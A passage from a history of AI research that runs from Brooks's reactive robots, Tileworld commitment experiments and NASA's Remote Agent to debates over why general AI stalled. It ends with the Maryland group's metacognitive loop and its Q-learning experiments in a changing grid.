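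The robot spent several hours moving around a laboratory and a machine room. With only layer 0 running, it found an empty space and stayed there until someone approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway. With layer 2, it went around people who stepped in front of it and still reached its destination. Sometimes a sonar error gave it a destination behind a wall, and it drove up to the wall and stopped where the pull of the destination and the push of the wall cancelled out. After a few seconds, layer 2 detected that the robot was idle and chose another corridor.

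The robot got away from the wall without any information about walls or sonar errors, because being idle for too long made it start over. But it escaped by giving up its destination, and it kept no record of it. This doesn't matter for a robot that is only exploring, but a robot sent to fetch medicine would have had no way to resume its errand.

Later robots from Brooks's laboratory took the same principles further. Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in the late 1980s, searched offices for drink cans and picked them up. The modules that controlled its arm monitored the wheels and started the arm reaching when the wheels stopped turning, so they didn't need a message that the robot had reached a can. Brooks's slogan for this was that the world is its own best model. A sensor reading taken at the moment of action is less likely to be out of date than a stored model.

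### Tasks that depend on absent things

The slogan only helps if the relevant part of the world is within range of the sensors. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made this the main point of his reply to Brooks, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991). He agreed that a surprising amount of skilled behaviour needs no model. Someone doing a jigsaw, for example, can look for a matching corner and try a piece to see whether it fits. They don't need to look ahead, because a correct move never spoils a later one.

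Many other activities lack these properties. Kirsh listed five kinds: activities that require predicting other agents, responding to events beyond the senses, taking an outside view of the situation (as in following advice), or solving problems, and creative activities such as conversation. Pouring tea may need little more than good perception, but making tea for visitors also involves working out how many are coming and whether there are enough cups, which can't be learned by looking at the kettle. A robot guided only by what it senses can prepare for a future event only if it can already sense some sign of that event.

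Kirsh also objected that a robot often can't choose the right remedy for a failure from what it observes on the surface, because the same failure can call for different remedies. A radio repairman whose usual adjustments don't work, for example, has to reason about what might be causing the fault. Kirsh thought that a robot that responds to failure by falling back on a simpler behaviour had some robustness, since reporting failure is better than trying something clumsy, but that it would need a model of its task to do any better.

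According to Kirsh, Brooks held that about 97 per cent of human activity requires no concepts, and that researchers would misunderstand the rest until they had understood this part. Brooks's published wording was less absolute. The University at Buffalo course notes *Brooks* quote his claim that representation is the wrong unit of abstraction for "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems", and suggest that this may leave room for representation in language, problem solving, reasoning and memory. Anna Jordanous's history of the debate, *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), quotes his complaint that critics took him to be advocating no representation at all. He accepted partial models that served a particular behaviour, but rejected explicit statements of goals inside the machine. A robot would seem to need such statements to judge whether an improvised step still serves its task.

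The best evidence on Brooks's side came from Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in his laboratory around 1990. Toto followed walls and stored each landmark it detected as a separate small behaviour, connected to those of neighbouring landmarks. A user could send the robot to a landmark out of sight by activating that landmark's behaviour. The signal then spread through the connections to the robot's position and indicated which way to go. Toto could therefore head for places out of sight without a central model, but it did so by storing a map and a destination, which was much of what Kirsh was asking for. Nobody knew how far such a design could extend to counting teacups or predicting a visitor's wishes. Kirsh's position also rested partly on guesswork, since he admitted that only timing measurements could settle whether people can consult their memories in the middle of most actions.

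### Intentions as a limit on thinking

One of Kirsh's examples was his drive home, on which he had to choose between a boulevard and the highway. The choice takes thought, but a driver who reconsidered it at every junction would endanger other traffic. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, and David Israel and Martha Pollack of SRI addressed this problem in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). They started from the fact that thinking takes time and the world may change in the meantime. An agent that tried to work out the best action at every moment might always be choosing for a situation that no longer existed.

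They proposed that intentions reduce how much an agent has to think. An intention gives the agent a specific problem to solve, which is how to carry it out, and spares it from evaluating options that conflict with it. Suppose a robot intends to reach a pharmacy by five o'clock. If someone asks it to post a letter on the way, the robot can consider the request because it fits the plan. But if someone asks it to deliver a parcel across town at half past four, a compatibility filter discards the request without weighing it up.

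If the filter blocked every option that conflicted with the agent's plan, the agent would never reconsider the plan, so Bratman and colleagues added an override, a set of conditions under which the agent does consider a conflicting option. For example, an agent on its way to the pharmacy should consider responding to a call reporting that the patient has collapsed. Checking for an override has to take much less computation than proper deliberation, or the agent saves nothing by having it.

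The override can be too easy or too hard to trigger. An agent with an easily triggered override is cautious, and often wastes time reconsidering a plan that it then keeps. A bold agent, whose override is hard to trigger, misses some changes worth making. Bratman and colleagues argued that designers should judge a setting by its results over many situations. A bold agent may be well designed even if it occasionally misses an opportunity, because checking every time might have left it worse off overall. They had no figures for how bold an agent should be, and thought it would depend on the agent's surroundings.

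### Measuring commitment in Tileworld

Pollack and Marc Ringuette built Tileworld to look for such figures, and introduced it in 1990. It is a simulated grid containing an agent, tiles, obstacles and holes. The agent moves one square at a time and pushes tiles into holes, earning a hole's points once it has filled the hole completely. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear while the agent is thinking or moving. The experimenter can change how fast this happens, how much the holes vary in value and how the agent makes its decisions.

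Their agent used the filter and override from the 1988 paper. While it was working on one hole, it ignored any other unless the new hole's value exceeded the current one's by some threshold. Raising the threshold made the agent bolder and less cautious. In these first experiments, strict filtering did not clearly improve the agent's score, and they suspected that deliberation was so quick in Tileworld that avoiding it saved little time.

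David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, working in Melbourne, tested the idea more systematically in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They simplified the game by removing the tiles, so the agent scored just by reaching a hole. They measured effectiveness as

effectiveness = points the agent scored / total points of all the holes that appeared.

In one set of experiments, researchers varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how many steps the agent took before replanning. The boldest agent finished each plan before making another, and the most cautious replanned after every step.

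Suppose a hole is ten steps away and making a plan takes as long as one step. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 11 units of time, while the cautious agent plans before each step and arrives after 20. If making a plan takes as long as four steps, the bold agent needs 14 units and the cautious one 50. But if the hole disappears when the agent is halfway there, the cautious agent turns to another hole at once, while the bold one keeps going to the empty square.

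All the agents did worse as the world changed faster. In slowly changing worlds, the bold agent did best, because the cautious one spent its time confirming plans that were still good. In quickly changing worlds, the cautious agent could do better if planning took little time. The longer planning took, the narrower the range of conditions in which frequent replanning was worthwhile.

Kinny and Georgeff then tried agents that kept to their plans but replanned when particular events occurred. A bold agent that replanned when its target hole disappeared did considerably better than one that carried on, and reacting to the appearance of better holes could also help. This result is more useful than the best setting for boldness because it suggests that an agent can keep to its plan and monitor the few conditions that would make it pointless, instead of reconsidering at a fixed rate.

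These agents had advantages that a robot would not have. They had complete and up-to-date information about the grid, and they detected changes without effort. The experimenters could pick the right events to monitor because only a few kinds of event were possible. Brooks had warned that a simulation without realistic errors leads to incorrect control algorithms, and his own simulated robot turned and travelled inaccurately and received false sonar echoes. Oren Etzioni defended software test beds in general in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), partly because they make systematic experiments much cheaper. Nobody could have run a real robot through as many combinations of planning time and rates of change as the Tileworld experiments covered. The experiments established how commitment, planning time and change affect one another, but a designer would still need to measure all three for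 a particular machine.

### A planner in charge of a spacecraft

By the 1990s, many robot builders were combining planning with reaction. A common design had three layers, with fast reactive control at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and between them a program that carried out the plan and dealt with minor problems. In May 1999, NASA tested a design of this general kind, the Remote Agent, on Deep Space One, a probe launched the previous October to try out new technology. Controllers sent the Remote Agent goals, and it worked out on board the detailed sequence of timed commands that they would normally have sent.

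The planner turned the goals into a schedule that avoided conflicts between them. For example, the craft had to point its camera at asteroids to determine its position and its ion engine in a particular direction to stay on course, and it couldn't always do both at once. The planner gave many activities a range of permissible times and specified only the necessary order, such as finishing a turn before taking a picture, so the plan could still be valid if a turn took longer than expected.

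The executive carried out the plan, breaking each activity into commands and choosing exact times within the permitted ranges. The diagnosis program, Livingstone, used a model of each component's normal states and likely faults to compare expected behavior with the sensor readings. If the executive commanded a valve to open and the sensors showed no thrust, Livingstone searched for the most probable combination of component states that would explain the readings. The valve might be stuck or the sensor might be wrong, and readings from elsewhere could help distinguish the two. Livingstone could then suggest a way to restore the function that the executive needed.

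The three programs could therefore respond to trouble at different levels. If a repair restored what the plan required, the executive carried on with the plan. If not, the executive put the craft in a safe condition and asked the planner for a new plan that took account of the fault. PLANEX had called on STRIPS in a similar way. The important addition was a program that tried to work out what had gone wrong.

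The team tested this with simulated faults, feeding the software false readings while the hardware worked normally. In the first run, which began on 17 May, the camera appeared to be stuck on. The executive couldn't turn it off, so the planner produced a new plan that allowed for the power it was using. The second run, on 21 May, simulated three more faults. An electronics unit stopped responding, and the Remote Agent reactivated it. A sensor gave a false reading, which the Remote Agent identified as unreliable and ignored. A thruster appeared to be stuck shut, and the Remote Agent switched to controlling the craft's orientation without it.

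These responses were appropriate and varied, and the agent kept working towards the mission's goals. The engineers had chosen the faults, though, and Livingstone's models covered the components involved. The two runs showed that the programs could work together in space, but they provide little evidence about how the agent would handle faults that nobody had modelled.

One such fault occurred on 18 May, during the first run, when the Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine. Two parts of the executive that ran at the same time were each waiting for the other. One part had checked whether an event had occurred and then, a fraction of a second later, started waiting for a signal that it had. If the event occurred within that gap, the part missed the signal and waited indefinitely. Extensive testing on the ground hadn't revealed the mistake, because it caused a failure only when the event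 fell within the gap. The team stopped the run with about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives achieved, and completed the rest on 21 May.

Livingstone could not diagnose the stall because it had models of valves, switches and sensors but not of the Remote Agent's own programs. People on the ground noticed the stall because the engine was still running. In 1997, a NASA group led by Klaus Havelund had used a formal checking tool on part of the executive and found several errors in how its parts shared information. After the flight, the group recognised that the error behind the stall was very similar to one of these, but in a section of the program they hadn't checked. Correcting the earlier error had not removed this one. A simple check that the executive was still issuing its scheduled commands would have detected a stall caused by either.

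## Why researchers thought the goal had been missed, 1995–2010

In July 2006, AI researchers met at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer workshop that gave their field its name. According to The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to college after 50 yrs* (2006), the three-day programme had more than 40 presentations, mostly about the future, and DARPA contributed $200,000. By then a program had beaten the world chess champion and another had run a spacecraft, but nobody could move either program to a different job. Several senior researchers had been trying to explain why. Some thought the field was badly organised, and others thought its programs lacked some particular ability. A few thought there was less to explain, because narrow programs had mostly done what their builders wanted.

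### The pull of narrow performance

Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, thought the field had changed its aim. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he recalled that AI researchers originally wanted to build programs with people's general problem-solving abilities. They later shifted their emphasis to what he called performance programs, which are highly competent in one limited area.

Specialised systems were attractive because their benefits could be measured. DEC could count the money that XCON saved, whereas nobody could measure a small gain in generality, let alone sell one. In 1997 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had helped to found the expert-system company Teknowledge, concluded that such successes didn't add up to a more general machine, because systems became less general as they became more useful. Builders of a useful program fit it closely to one organisation's users, data, computers and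 ways of working. This takes most of the effort and prevents anyone from using the program's knowledge elsewhere. A speech program might do better with information from a vision program about what the speaker is pointing at, but the two programs are usually too different to connect.

The appeal of narrow work came rather late to explain why general machines never appeared. Feigenbaum's group turned to chemistry in 1965, when general methods had solved little more than puzzles. If those methods had been improving steadily, sponsors would have had progress to weigh against the savings from narrow programs.

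### A field in pieces

Ronald Brachman, who had recently run a DARPA research office, worried about divisions among researchers. In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Brachman (2006) described a field that had been unified 25 years earlier and was now a loose set of specialities whose researchers had little interest in one another's work. He thought intelligent behaviour came from many parts working together, none of them intelligent alone, so a field that assigns each part to a different community leaves nobody to study how the parts interact.

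A later article he wrote with two colleagues illustrates this with the example of someone assembling a desk from a kit. Seeing the boards, reading the instructions and knowing what drawers are for are separate abilities, but the person needs all of them to notice that a drawer is going in upside down. Similarly, Daniel Bobrow of the research institute PARC wrote in *AAAI* (2005) that the most important challenge facing AI was getting components to interact in larger systems.

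Sloman's *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again* (2006) explained how the field had split. As AI grew, researchers could barely keep up with their own areas. Most had come from other disciplines and had to learn AI quickly, often by reading only what their supervisors read. Extravagant predictions also failed, and each time researchers blamed their tools or form of representation and switched to another, such as neural networks, evolutionary methods or reactive robots. Each switch created another faction. Sloman warned that researchers were misdiagnosing these failures, and his warning applies to most of the technical explanations his colleagues were offering at the time.

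Specialisation alone is weak evidence that something has gone wrong, since most successful sciences specialise too. It may also have been impossible to join the specialised pieces together. *Architectures for Intelligent Systems* says that attempts to build general-purpose systems produced only clever demonstrations. Its possible explanations include that researchers hadn't yet found the right architecture, and that human intelligence is too flexible for any fixed architecture to capture more than one aspect of it.

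### Strategic Computing

If Brachman was right, research should have gone better when somebody paid people to join the parts. DARPA had done this from 1983 to 1993 through its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion on faster computers, AI software to run on them, and military applications that would use both. Two accounts describe the results. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) is an insider account, and *ARPA and SCI* is a review of the programme's history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman.

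| Part of the programme | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel computers | a billion arithmetic operations a second by 1992 | computers of this speed, and later much faster ones |
| Expert-system software | a general-purpose system with 30,000 rules, applying 12,000 a second | separate, less powerful software for each application |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | drive itself in unconstrained surroundings | about 5 km/h across country; 75% of test runs completed |
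| Pilot's Associate | act as a second crew member in a fighter aircraft | demonstrations, but no system for pilots to use |

Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. Faster computers could apply rules more quickly, but people still had to write them. By Roland and Shiman's figures, MYCIN's 475 rules had taken twenty person-years, or about 24 rules per person per year. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take over 1,200 person-years. DARPA hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to produce general tools that would speed up the work. By 1987 Jacob Schwartz, the official in charge, was about to end both contracts.

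The Autonomous Land Vehicle was an eight-wheeled machine that combined a camera, a laser scanner, a digital map and several programs, with contributions from six subcontractors. In August 1987 it made the first cross-country drive guided by its sensors. It could drive around isolated objects sticking up from the ground. Its chassis could reach 29 km/h on rough terrain, but it drove much more slowly in the tests, mainly because it was hard to process images quickly and accurately. DARPA cancelled the funding in 1988. The programme's vehicles were brittle. According to *ARPA and SCI*, slight differences in roads or scenery easily confused them.

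Lockheed's team for the Pilot's Associate built five expert systems for jobs such as assessing the situation and planning tactics. The engineers had specified in detail how these would exchange information, and the exchange worked. But when they first ran all five together, each pursued its own strategy, and the pilot got conflicting advice. One program might recommend an attack while another recommended saving fuel. The team added a "plan and goal graph", a shared structure that related the programs' plans to the pilot's intentions and actions, so that all five worked towards the same goals. A machine needs something like this to keep track of its overall aim, and the team discovered the need for it only when they ran the programs together.

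That supports Brachman's explanation better than anything else in the programme. But the Pilot's Associate fell short, partly because nobody had a general method for geometric reasoning, such as recognising another aircraft's manoeuvre and projecting where it would lead, and integrating existing technologies could not provide one. The order of events also fits his explanation poorly. As Brachman, Gunning and Burke acknowledged, DARPA concentrated on individual technologies after the integrated projects had disappointed it, so specialisation was partly a result of the failure.

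The review concludes from Roland and Shiman's history that technical limits were far more to blame than DARPA's managers, although Roland and Shiman gave the managers a great deal of attention. It remarks that "it's harder to fake a robot not running into trees". The review seems right about the vehicles, but the programme tested integration using the cameras, computers and hand-written rules of the 1980s, which leaves open what joining better parts would achieve.

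### Common sense, reflection and three temptations

In a 2006 talk at Stanford, published two years later as "The Voice of the Turtle", Lenat listed ten factors that had delayed AI. His work on Cyc rested on the view that programs lack common sense. Cyc's own record was the obvious evidence against this explanation, but it is hard to refute because Lenat could always reply that Cyc was still too small.

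In a speech at a DARPA conference in 2002, Brachman had named a different missing ability. He complained that programs kept getting larger, which gave them more ways to go wrong, yet a computer couldn't explain what it was doing or avoid repeating a mistake. He wanted systems with three kinds of process:

- Reactive processes do what people do without thinking, such as most of the moment-to-moment work of driving.
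- Deliberative processes reason and plan, for example to choose a turning that leads to the destination.
- Reflective processes monitor the system's own reasoning, so that it can stop when it is getting nowhere and try another approach or ask for information.

Brachman thought reflection could be the key to making systems less fragile when they receive unforeseen inputs. The Remote Agent's stall fits this idea well, since nothing on board monitored the agent's own programs. But his speech was proposing research, and his evidence was mostly that people can step back from a problem. He cited no experiment in which reflection had made a program more robust.

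Perlis, of the Maryland group, reached a similar diagnosis. In *BICA and Beyond* (2010), he argued that AI systems lacked the ability to handle anomalies rationally, by which he meant only noticing signs that things are getting unusual, not being clever. He thought researchers had neglected this ability because they gave in to three temptations.

One approach was to build in the right response to each anomaly. Perlis's example was the large literature on logics for exceptions. A designer can add an exception for a penguin fitted with a propeller, but nobody can foresee every such case. This criticism of those logics is fair, but it is less convincing against built-in responses in general, since Voyager 2's scheduled reset covers many different mishaps and Perlis's own remedy includes a short list of all-purpose responses.

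Leaving everything to learning also had a drawback. Neural networks and genetic algorithms can adapt, often slowly, but they have no way to determine when they need to learn, what to learn or how. Wilson's XCS, for example, makes the same small adjustment after an unlucky result as after a permanent change in the world. Training with enough variety might remove the need for such decisions, but somebody would have to foresee what variety the system needed.

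Researchers had also been tempted to insist on consistency. Suppose that the desert vehicle expects to have moved forward, and its position readings imply that it hasn't. If its program stores both as beliefs, ordinary logic allows the following proof:

1. P (the vehicle has moved)
2. ¬P (the vehicle has not moved)
3. P ∨ Q (from 1, since "P or Q" is true whenever P is)
4. Q (from 2 and 3, since one of P and Q is true and it isn't P)

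Once its beliefs contradict each other, the program can prove any statement at all. It can prove "the way ahead is clear" and, just as validly, "the way ahead is blocked". Its conclusions become worthless just when it has detected that something is wrong. Perlis pointed out that the logics for exceptions have the same defect.

Engineers had already found ways around this, though. When the Remote Agent's diagnosis program found such a mismatch, it looked for a fault instead of reasoning as if both sides were true. Consistency was therefore an obstacle mainly for programs that kept all their beliefs in a single logical store.

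Perlis admitted that it had not yet been shown whether handling anomalies was the missing ingredient. His proposed remedy, the metacognitive loop, requires a system to have suitable expectations and some idea of why they might be violated. He acknowledged that meeting one of these requirements could be as hard as solving the original problem.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both extremely well and without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard because they aren't very good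 at it.

This helps to explain why expert systems came first. A specialist can state many of the rules for choosing an antibiotic, but nobody can state how they recognise a rabbit in a photograph. MYCIN relied on doctors for visual observation, but the Autonomous Land Vehicle had to process images itself, and this was its main difficulty.

Moravec also estimated how much computing power perception takes. In a 1998 article he started from the retina, which processes an image of about a million points some ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina would take

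1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the part of the retina that does this work, so Moravec scaled up his figure for the retina and rounded the result to 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. By his account, most AI programs until about 1990 had run on computers that managed roughly a million instructions a second, a thousandth of his figure for one retina.

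The step from retina to brain is crude, because it assumes that all nervous tissue does about the same amount of computing per gram. Computing power isn't sufficient either. Strategic Computing got its fast computers, but the expert systems could make little use of them. The observation also leaves out the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, which attract less comment. Common sense is another difficulty, because people can effortlessly work out that Wellington must have heard of Napoleon's death without using any ancient skill of seeing or moving.

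### The defence of narrow AI

Hayes-Roth criticised the field himself but rejected the talk of failure. Hundreds of organisations were using thousands of AI applications, and some had earned back many times their cost. He also wrote that in successful projects, talented people built the program for one customer, the task was narrow and had a single objective, the surroundings were stable, and the same kind of problem kept recurring. Brittleness does relatively little harm under these conditions because surprises are rare.

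His biggest example was a program that the US military used for planning during the 1991 Gulf War. *ARPA and SCI* describes a similar success and names the program as DART, a logistics planner that came out of Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman wrote that DART saved more than all of Strategic Computing had cost. DARPA's director at the time reportedly went further, claiming that within months it had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. The director was not a neutral judge, and the review notes that such savings may reflect how inefficient military logistics had been. If even the smaller claim is true, Strategic Computing was a good investment, although it missed its main goal.

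When narrow programs did fail, the cause was often outside the program. *Often, It's Not about the AI* (Jacobstein, 2008) lists typical cases. The specialist who supplied the knowledge moves to a more urgent project, or the manager who championed the system changes jobs. The system works only on a computer platform that its manufacturer has abandoned. It may even produce good results that nobody reports to the people who control the budget. All software projects face these risks, and Jacobstein argued that critics shouldn't count such cases against AI.

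Jacobstein gave no figures for how common these causes were, and he headed Teknowledge, which had an interest in the answer. His list explains why organisations abandon programs that work, but not why MYCIN prescribed only an antibiotic for cholera. Some of the experts McCarthy consulted considered MYCIN unusable because it couldn't detect its own limits. Jacobstein accepted that narrow applications don't lead directly to general intelligence, so his defence is compatible with most of the other explanations.

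### What each explanation predicted

Nilsson predicted in 1995 that general programs were about to return and would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do. On this view, the years of narrow work had been worthwhile because they supplied those tools.

Brachman hoped that large projects and grand challenges would force specialists to work together. If he was right, combining existing parts would produce abilities that no amount of work on each part alone could. Sloman wanted researchers to agree first on detailed scenarios worth achieving, then work backwards to a series of milestones. They could do this without agreeing on methods, which might protect the field from changing fashions. Hayes-Roth wanted reusable components and long-term government support for a few domains, with performance across several tasks as the main test. He expected narrow applications to keep paying for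 themselves in the meantime, as long as their surroundings stayed stable.

Lenat's approach required more hand-written knowledge. He expected that, past some threshold, Cyc would begin to learn mostly by reading, and expert systems connected to it would fail less often on unfamiliar cases. Moravec expected progress to come with faster hardware, and predicted that cheap computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, later made a related argument for general learning methods that can exploit growing computing power.

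Brachman's 2002 speech and Perlis's paper both implied that a program that monitored itself would cope better with surprises, even those its designers had not foreseen. This prediction was much easier to test than the others. A researcher could add a monitor to an ordinary program, change the program's surroundings without warning, and measure how quickly it recovered with and without the monitor.

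## The metacognitive loop, 2001–2012

During the 2000s, the Maryland group led by Donald Perlis carried out this test and added monitors to programs for learning, navigation, games and conversation. The group called its method the metacognitive loop, or MCL. Metacognition is a system's monitoring and control of its own reasoning and performance. In the loop, the system notes an anomaly, assesses it and guides a response.

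### A few responses in place of a store of facts

Lenat wanted a huge store of general knowledge, whereas Haidarian and colleagues relied on their short list of all-purpose responses, such as trying again, asking for help, relearning something or giving up. They accepted that people also have many special methods, but thought people learn these as they meet each kind of problem, and so handle it faster the next time. A machine with the all-purpose responses and some ability to learn could do the same.

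Anderson and colleagues also argued that a program should monitor its own performance. The world is too big to model completely, and nobody knows in advance which changes in it will matter. A program is much smaller, and its designers know how to measure its performance. A change that harms the program will show up in those measures, and the program can ignore the rest. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that a program that monitors only its performance can miss opportunities. If it has learned to avoid a place, it won't detect that conditions there have improved.

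They also worked out when a monitor is worth having. Over a given period, let D be the number of real changes it detects and V the average benefit of responding to one. Let F be the number of false alarms and I the average cost of an unnecessary response. Leaving aside the cost of computing, the monitor improves performance if

D × V > F × I.

Suppose a monitor detects 4 real changes and the program gains 50 points from responding to each, for a total of 200. If the monitor also raises 30 false alarms and the program loses 10 points responding to each, it loses 300 and would do better without the monitor. With 15 false alarms, it loses only 150, so the monitor is worth having. A designer can therefore improve a monitor by reducing either the number of false alarms or the points lost in responding to each one.

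### A logic that keeps track of time

The loop grew out of active logic, a method of reasoning that Perlis and Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin began developing in the late 1980s. In active logic, every inference takes one time step, and the program reasons only from the beliefs it holds at the current step. Most logics treat every conclusion that follows from a set of beliefs as already available, but a real program has drawn only some of those conclusions and needs time to draw more.

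Three rules do most of the work. The clock rule replaces the belief "it is now step i" with "it is now step i + 1". The inheritance rule carries a belief forward to the next step, unless the belief is about the current time or the program also holds its negation. The third rule flags contradictions:

step i: P, ¬P
step i + 1: Contra(i, P, ¬P)

The new belief records that the program held both P and ¬P at step i.

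Anderson and Perlis illustrated these rules with two people, A and B, who have arranged to meet for lunch at noon. At 11:15, A believes that it is 11:15, that lunch is at 12:00, and that 11:45 is the time to leave. If each step takes a minute (a real program would be much faster), the clock rule changes the first belief to 11:16, then 11:17 and so on, while the inheritance rule preserves the other two. At 11:45 the current time matches the condition for leaving, and at 11:46 A gains the belief "go to lunch". A logic in which time stands still can represent the fact that A should leave at 11:45, but it has no step at which A concludes that 11:45 has arrived.

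B is already at the restaurant, and A is late. B's beliefs develop as follows:

| Time | B's beliefs about A |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | B expects to see A at 12:00; B doesn't see A |
| 12:01 | the expected time has come, so B should assert "I see A" |
| 12:02 | "I see A" and "I don't see A" |
| 12:03 | there was a contradiction at 12:02 |

By 12:03 B holds neither of the contradictory beliefs, because the inheritance rule hasn't carried them forward. B can now classify the anomaly as a missed appointment and choose a response listed for that type of anomaly, such as phoning A. As Perlis complained, ordinary logic would let B prove anything from the two beliefs, but such a proof takes several steps in active logic, and B will usually have dropped the beliefs before finishing it.

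The third rule detects only direct contradictions. If B believed that A was in Paris and also that A was about to walk in, the rule wouldn't apply until B derived "A is not in Paris". Anderson and Perlis accepted this limit because no general procedure can determine whether a rich set of beliefs is consistent, so any reasoner has to deal with contradictions as they come up. B may also have already drawn conclusions from the false belief, and the rule by itself doesn't withdraw them.

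Active logic was more important to the group's theory than to most of its programs. Perlis wrote in 2010 that their work on MCL had used active logic mostly as a conceptual motivation, and that they planned to build in an actual active-logic engine next.

### From a missing reward to a repair

In early versions of MCL, programmers wrote rules that linked violated expectations directly to responses. These rules depended on details of the monitored program, so each new program needed new ones. The group then tried to build a single monitor for any program. In *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, Schmill, Josyula and colleagues proposed that systems can fail in only a finite number of ways if one describes the failures abstractly enough. For example, a dead camera and a broken thermometer are both sensors that have stopped reporting.

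The general monitor contains three linked networks, for indications (signs that something is wrong), failures (possible causes) and responses. Anderson, Schmill and colleagues, in *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*, explained them with a learning program that moves around a grid and collects a reward in one corner. When it moves one square left into that corner, it has three expectations: its horizontal position will decrease by one, its vertical position will stay the same, and it will receive the reward. It reaches the right square, but the reward is no longer there. The monitor then works through the networks in order:

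1. **Indications.** The violated expectation has links to general categories such as "reward" and "effect of an action". The monitor concludes that an expected reward didn't arrive.
2. **Failures.** A missing reward suggests either a faulty sensor or an error in the program's model of the world. One kind of model error is a failed predictive model, which here means that the program's estimates of what its actions will earn no longer fit the grid.
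3. **Responses.** The remedy for this failure is to modify the predictive model. For the grid learner, this can mean exploring more, raising the learning rate so that new experience counts for more, or resetting, which discards everything it has learned.

The monitor needs the middle network because one indication can have several causes, and one cause can produce several indications. If the position readings had also been wrong, a faulty sensor would have been a more likely explanation.

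Cox and Perlis described how the monitor chooses a response. It treats each item in the networks as a statement that is true or false, and uses the observed indications to calculate the probability of each failure and the chance that each response will repair it. It then weighs that chance against the response's drawbacks. Suppose a repair is worth 100 points. More exploration has a 50 per cent chance of working and a penalty of 10 points, so its expected gain is 40. A reset has a 90 per cent chance but a penalty of 60, because the program has to learn everything again, so its expected gain is 30. The monitor therefore tries exploration first. If the reward is still missing afterwards, the monitor adds this to its evidence, and the chance that exploration will help might drop to 15 per cent. Exploration's expected gain would then be 5, so the monitor would choose the reset.

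Every response also creates a new expectation that it will work. If it fails, the monitor has another anomaly to handle, and its response to that one may fail too, so a program could spend all its time trying to fix failed repairs. To guard against this, Anderson and Perlis kept the monitor's reasoning simple and fast, and used active logic's clock to limit the time it could spend. If enough time passes without progress towards a goal, the monitor treats the delay as an anomaly and has to abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help. PLANEX, which supervised Shakey's plans, had no such limit and could have kept trying a jammed door forever.

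The program can adjust the time limit, which gives it some strategic perspective, but only if somebody has supplied information about how important its goals are.

### Learners in a changing grid

To measure the loop's effect, Anderson and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. The learner keeps a table with a value for each action in each square, which estimates how much reward the action leads to. After every action it updates the value:

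new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next square − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, which they set to 0.5, and γ, which they set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learner usually takes the action with the highest value, but 5 per cent of the time it acts at random to explore.

The grid measured 8 by 8 squares, with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 actions, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards and let the learner take another 10,000. They tried 22 different changes and ran each one 20 times. In the most drastic change, the rewards of 10 and −10 switched corners.

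An ordinary Q-learner recovers slowly from this swap. Ignoring later rewards, its value for stepping into the corner that used to be good drops from 10 to 0 on the first visit and to −5 on the second. But the values in squares further away still lead it towards that corner. It also still avoids the corner that has become good, so it can discover the improvement only through a random move. Even from a neighbouring square, the chance of that move is 0.05 × 1/4, or 1 in 80.

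Anderson and colleagues estimated the size of each change with the formula

degree = T/16 + 3 × V₊ + V₋

where T is the number of squares in which the best direction changes, V₊ is the number of rewards that go from negative to positive, and V₋ is the number that go from positive to negative. Swapping 10 and −10 scores 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8. Swapping 19 and 21 scores 0, because the best directions stay the same. They defined performance as the learner's average reward per action divided by the best average it could theoretically have achieved. The ordinary learner did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85.

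The simplest monitor discarded the whole table if the learner failed to get the expected reward three times in a row. This helped considerably after large changes but threw away a useful table after small ones. A more sensitive monitor also checked the time between rewards and the average reward. It reacted faster to large changes but overreacted to minor problems, and some learners used three or four tables in a single run. Two other versions kept the table and temporarily raised the rate of random moves to 80 per cent.

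The sophisticated version rated how serious each violation was. An unusually long wait for a reward scored two points, for example, and a negative reward that had become positive scored four. After three violations, the monitor discarded the table if the total was more than seven. Otherwise, as with three long waits, it raised the exploration rate, which then declined over 2,000 actions. After either response, the monitor waited 2,000 actions before responding again, to give the repair time to work.

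| Version | Response | Average performance after the change | Performance in the last 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | none | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple monitor | start again | 0.545 | not given |
| Sensitive monitor | start again | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | 80% random moves for 2,000 actions | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Declining exploration | 80% at first, falling to 5% | 0.526 | 0.66 |
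| Sophisticated monitor | start again or explore more | 0.567 | not given |

On average, the sophisticated monitor improved performance by 0.037, or about 7 per cent. This average includes small changes, after which there was little to gain. The relative benefit of even the simplest monitor increased with the size of the change (correlation 0.79). Steady exploration had the worst average because random moves earn little, but it had the best reported score at the end, so its average might have overtaken the others in a longer run.

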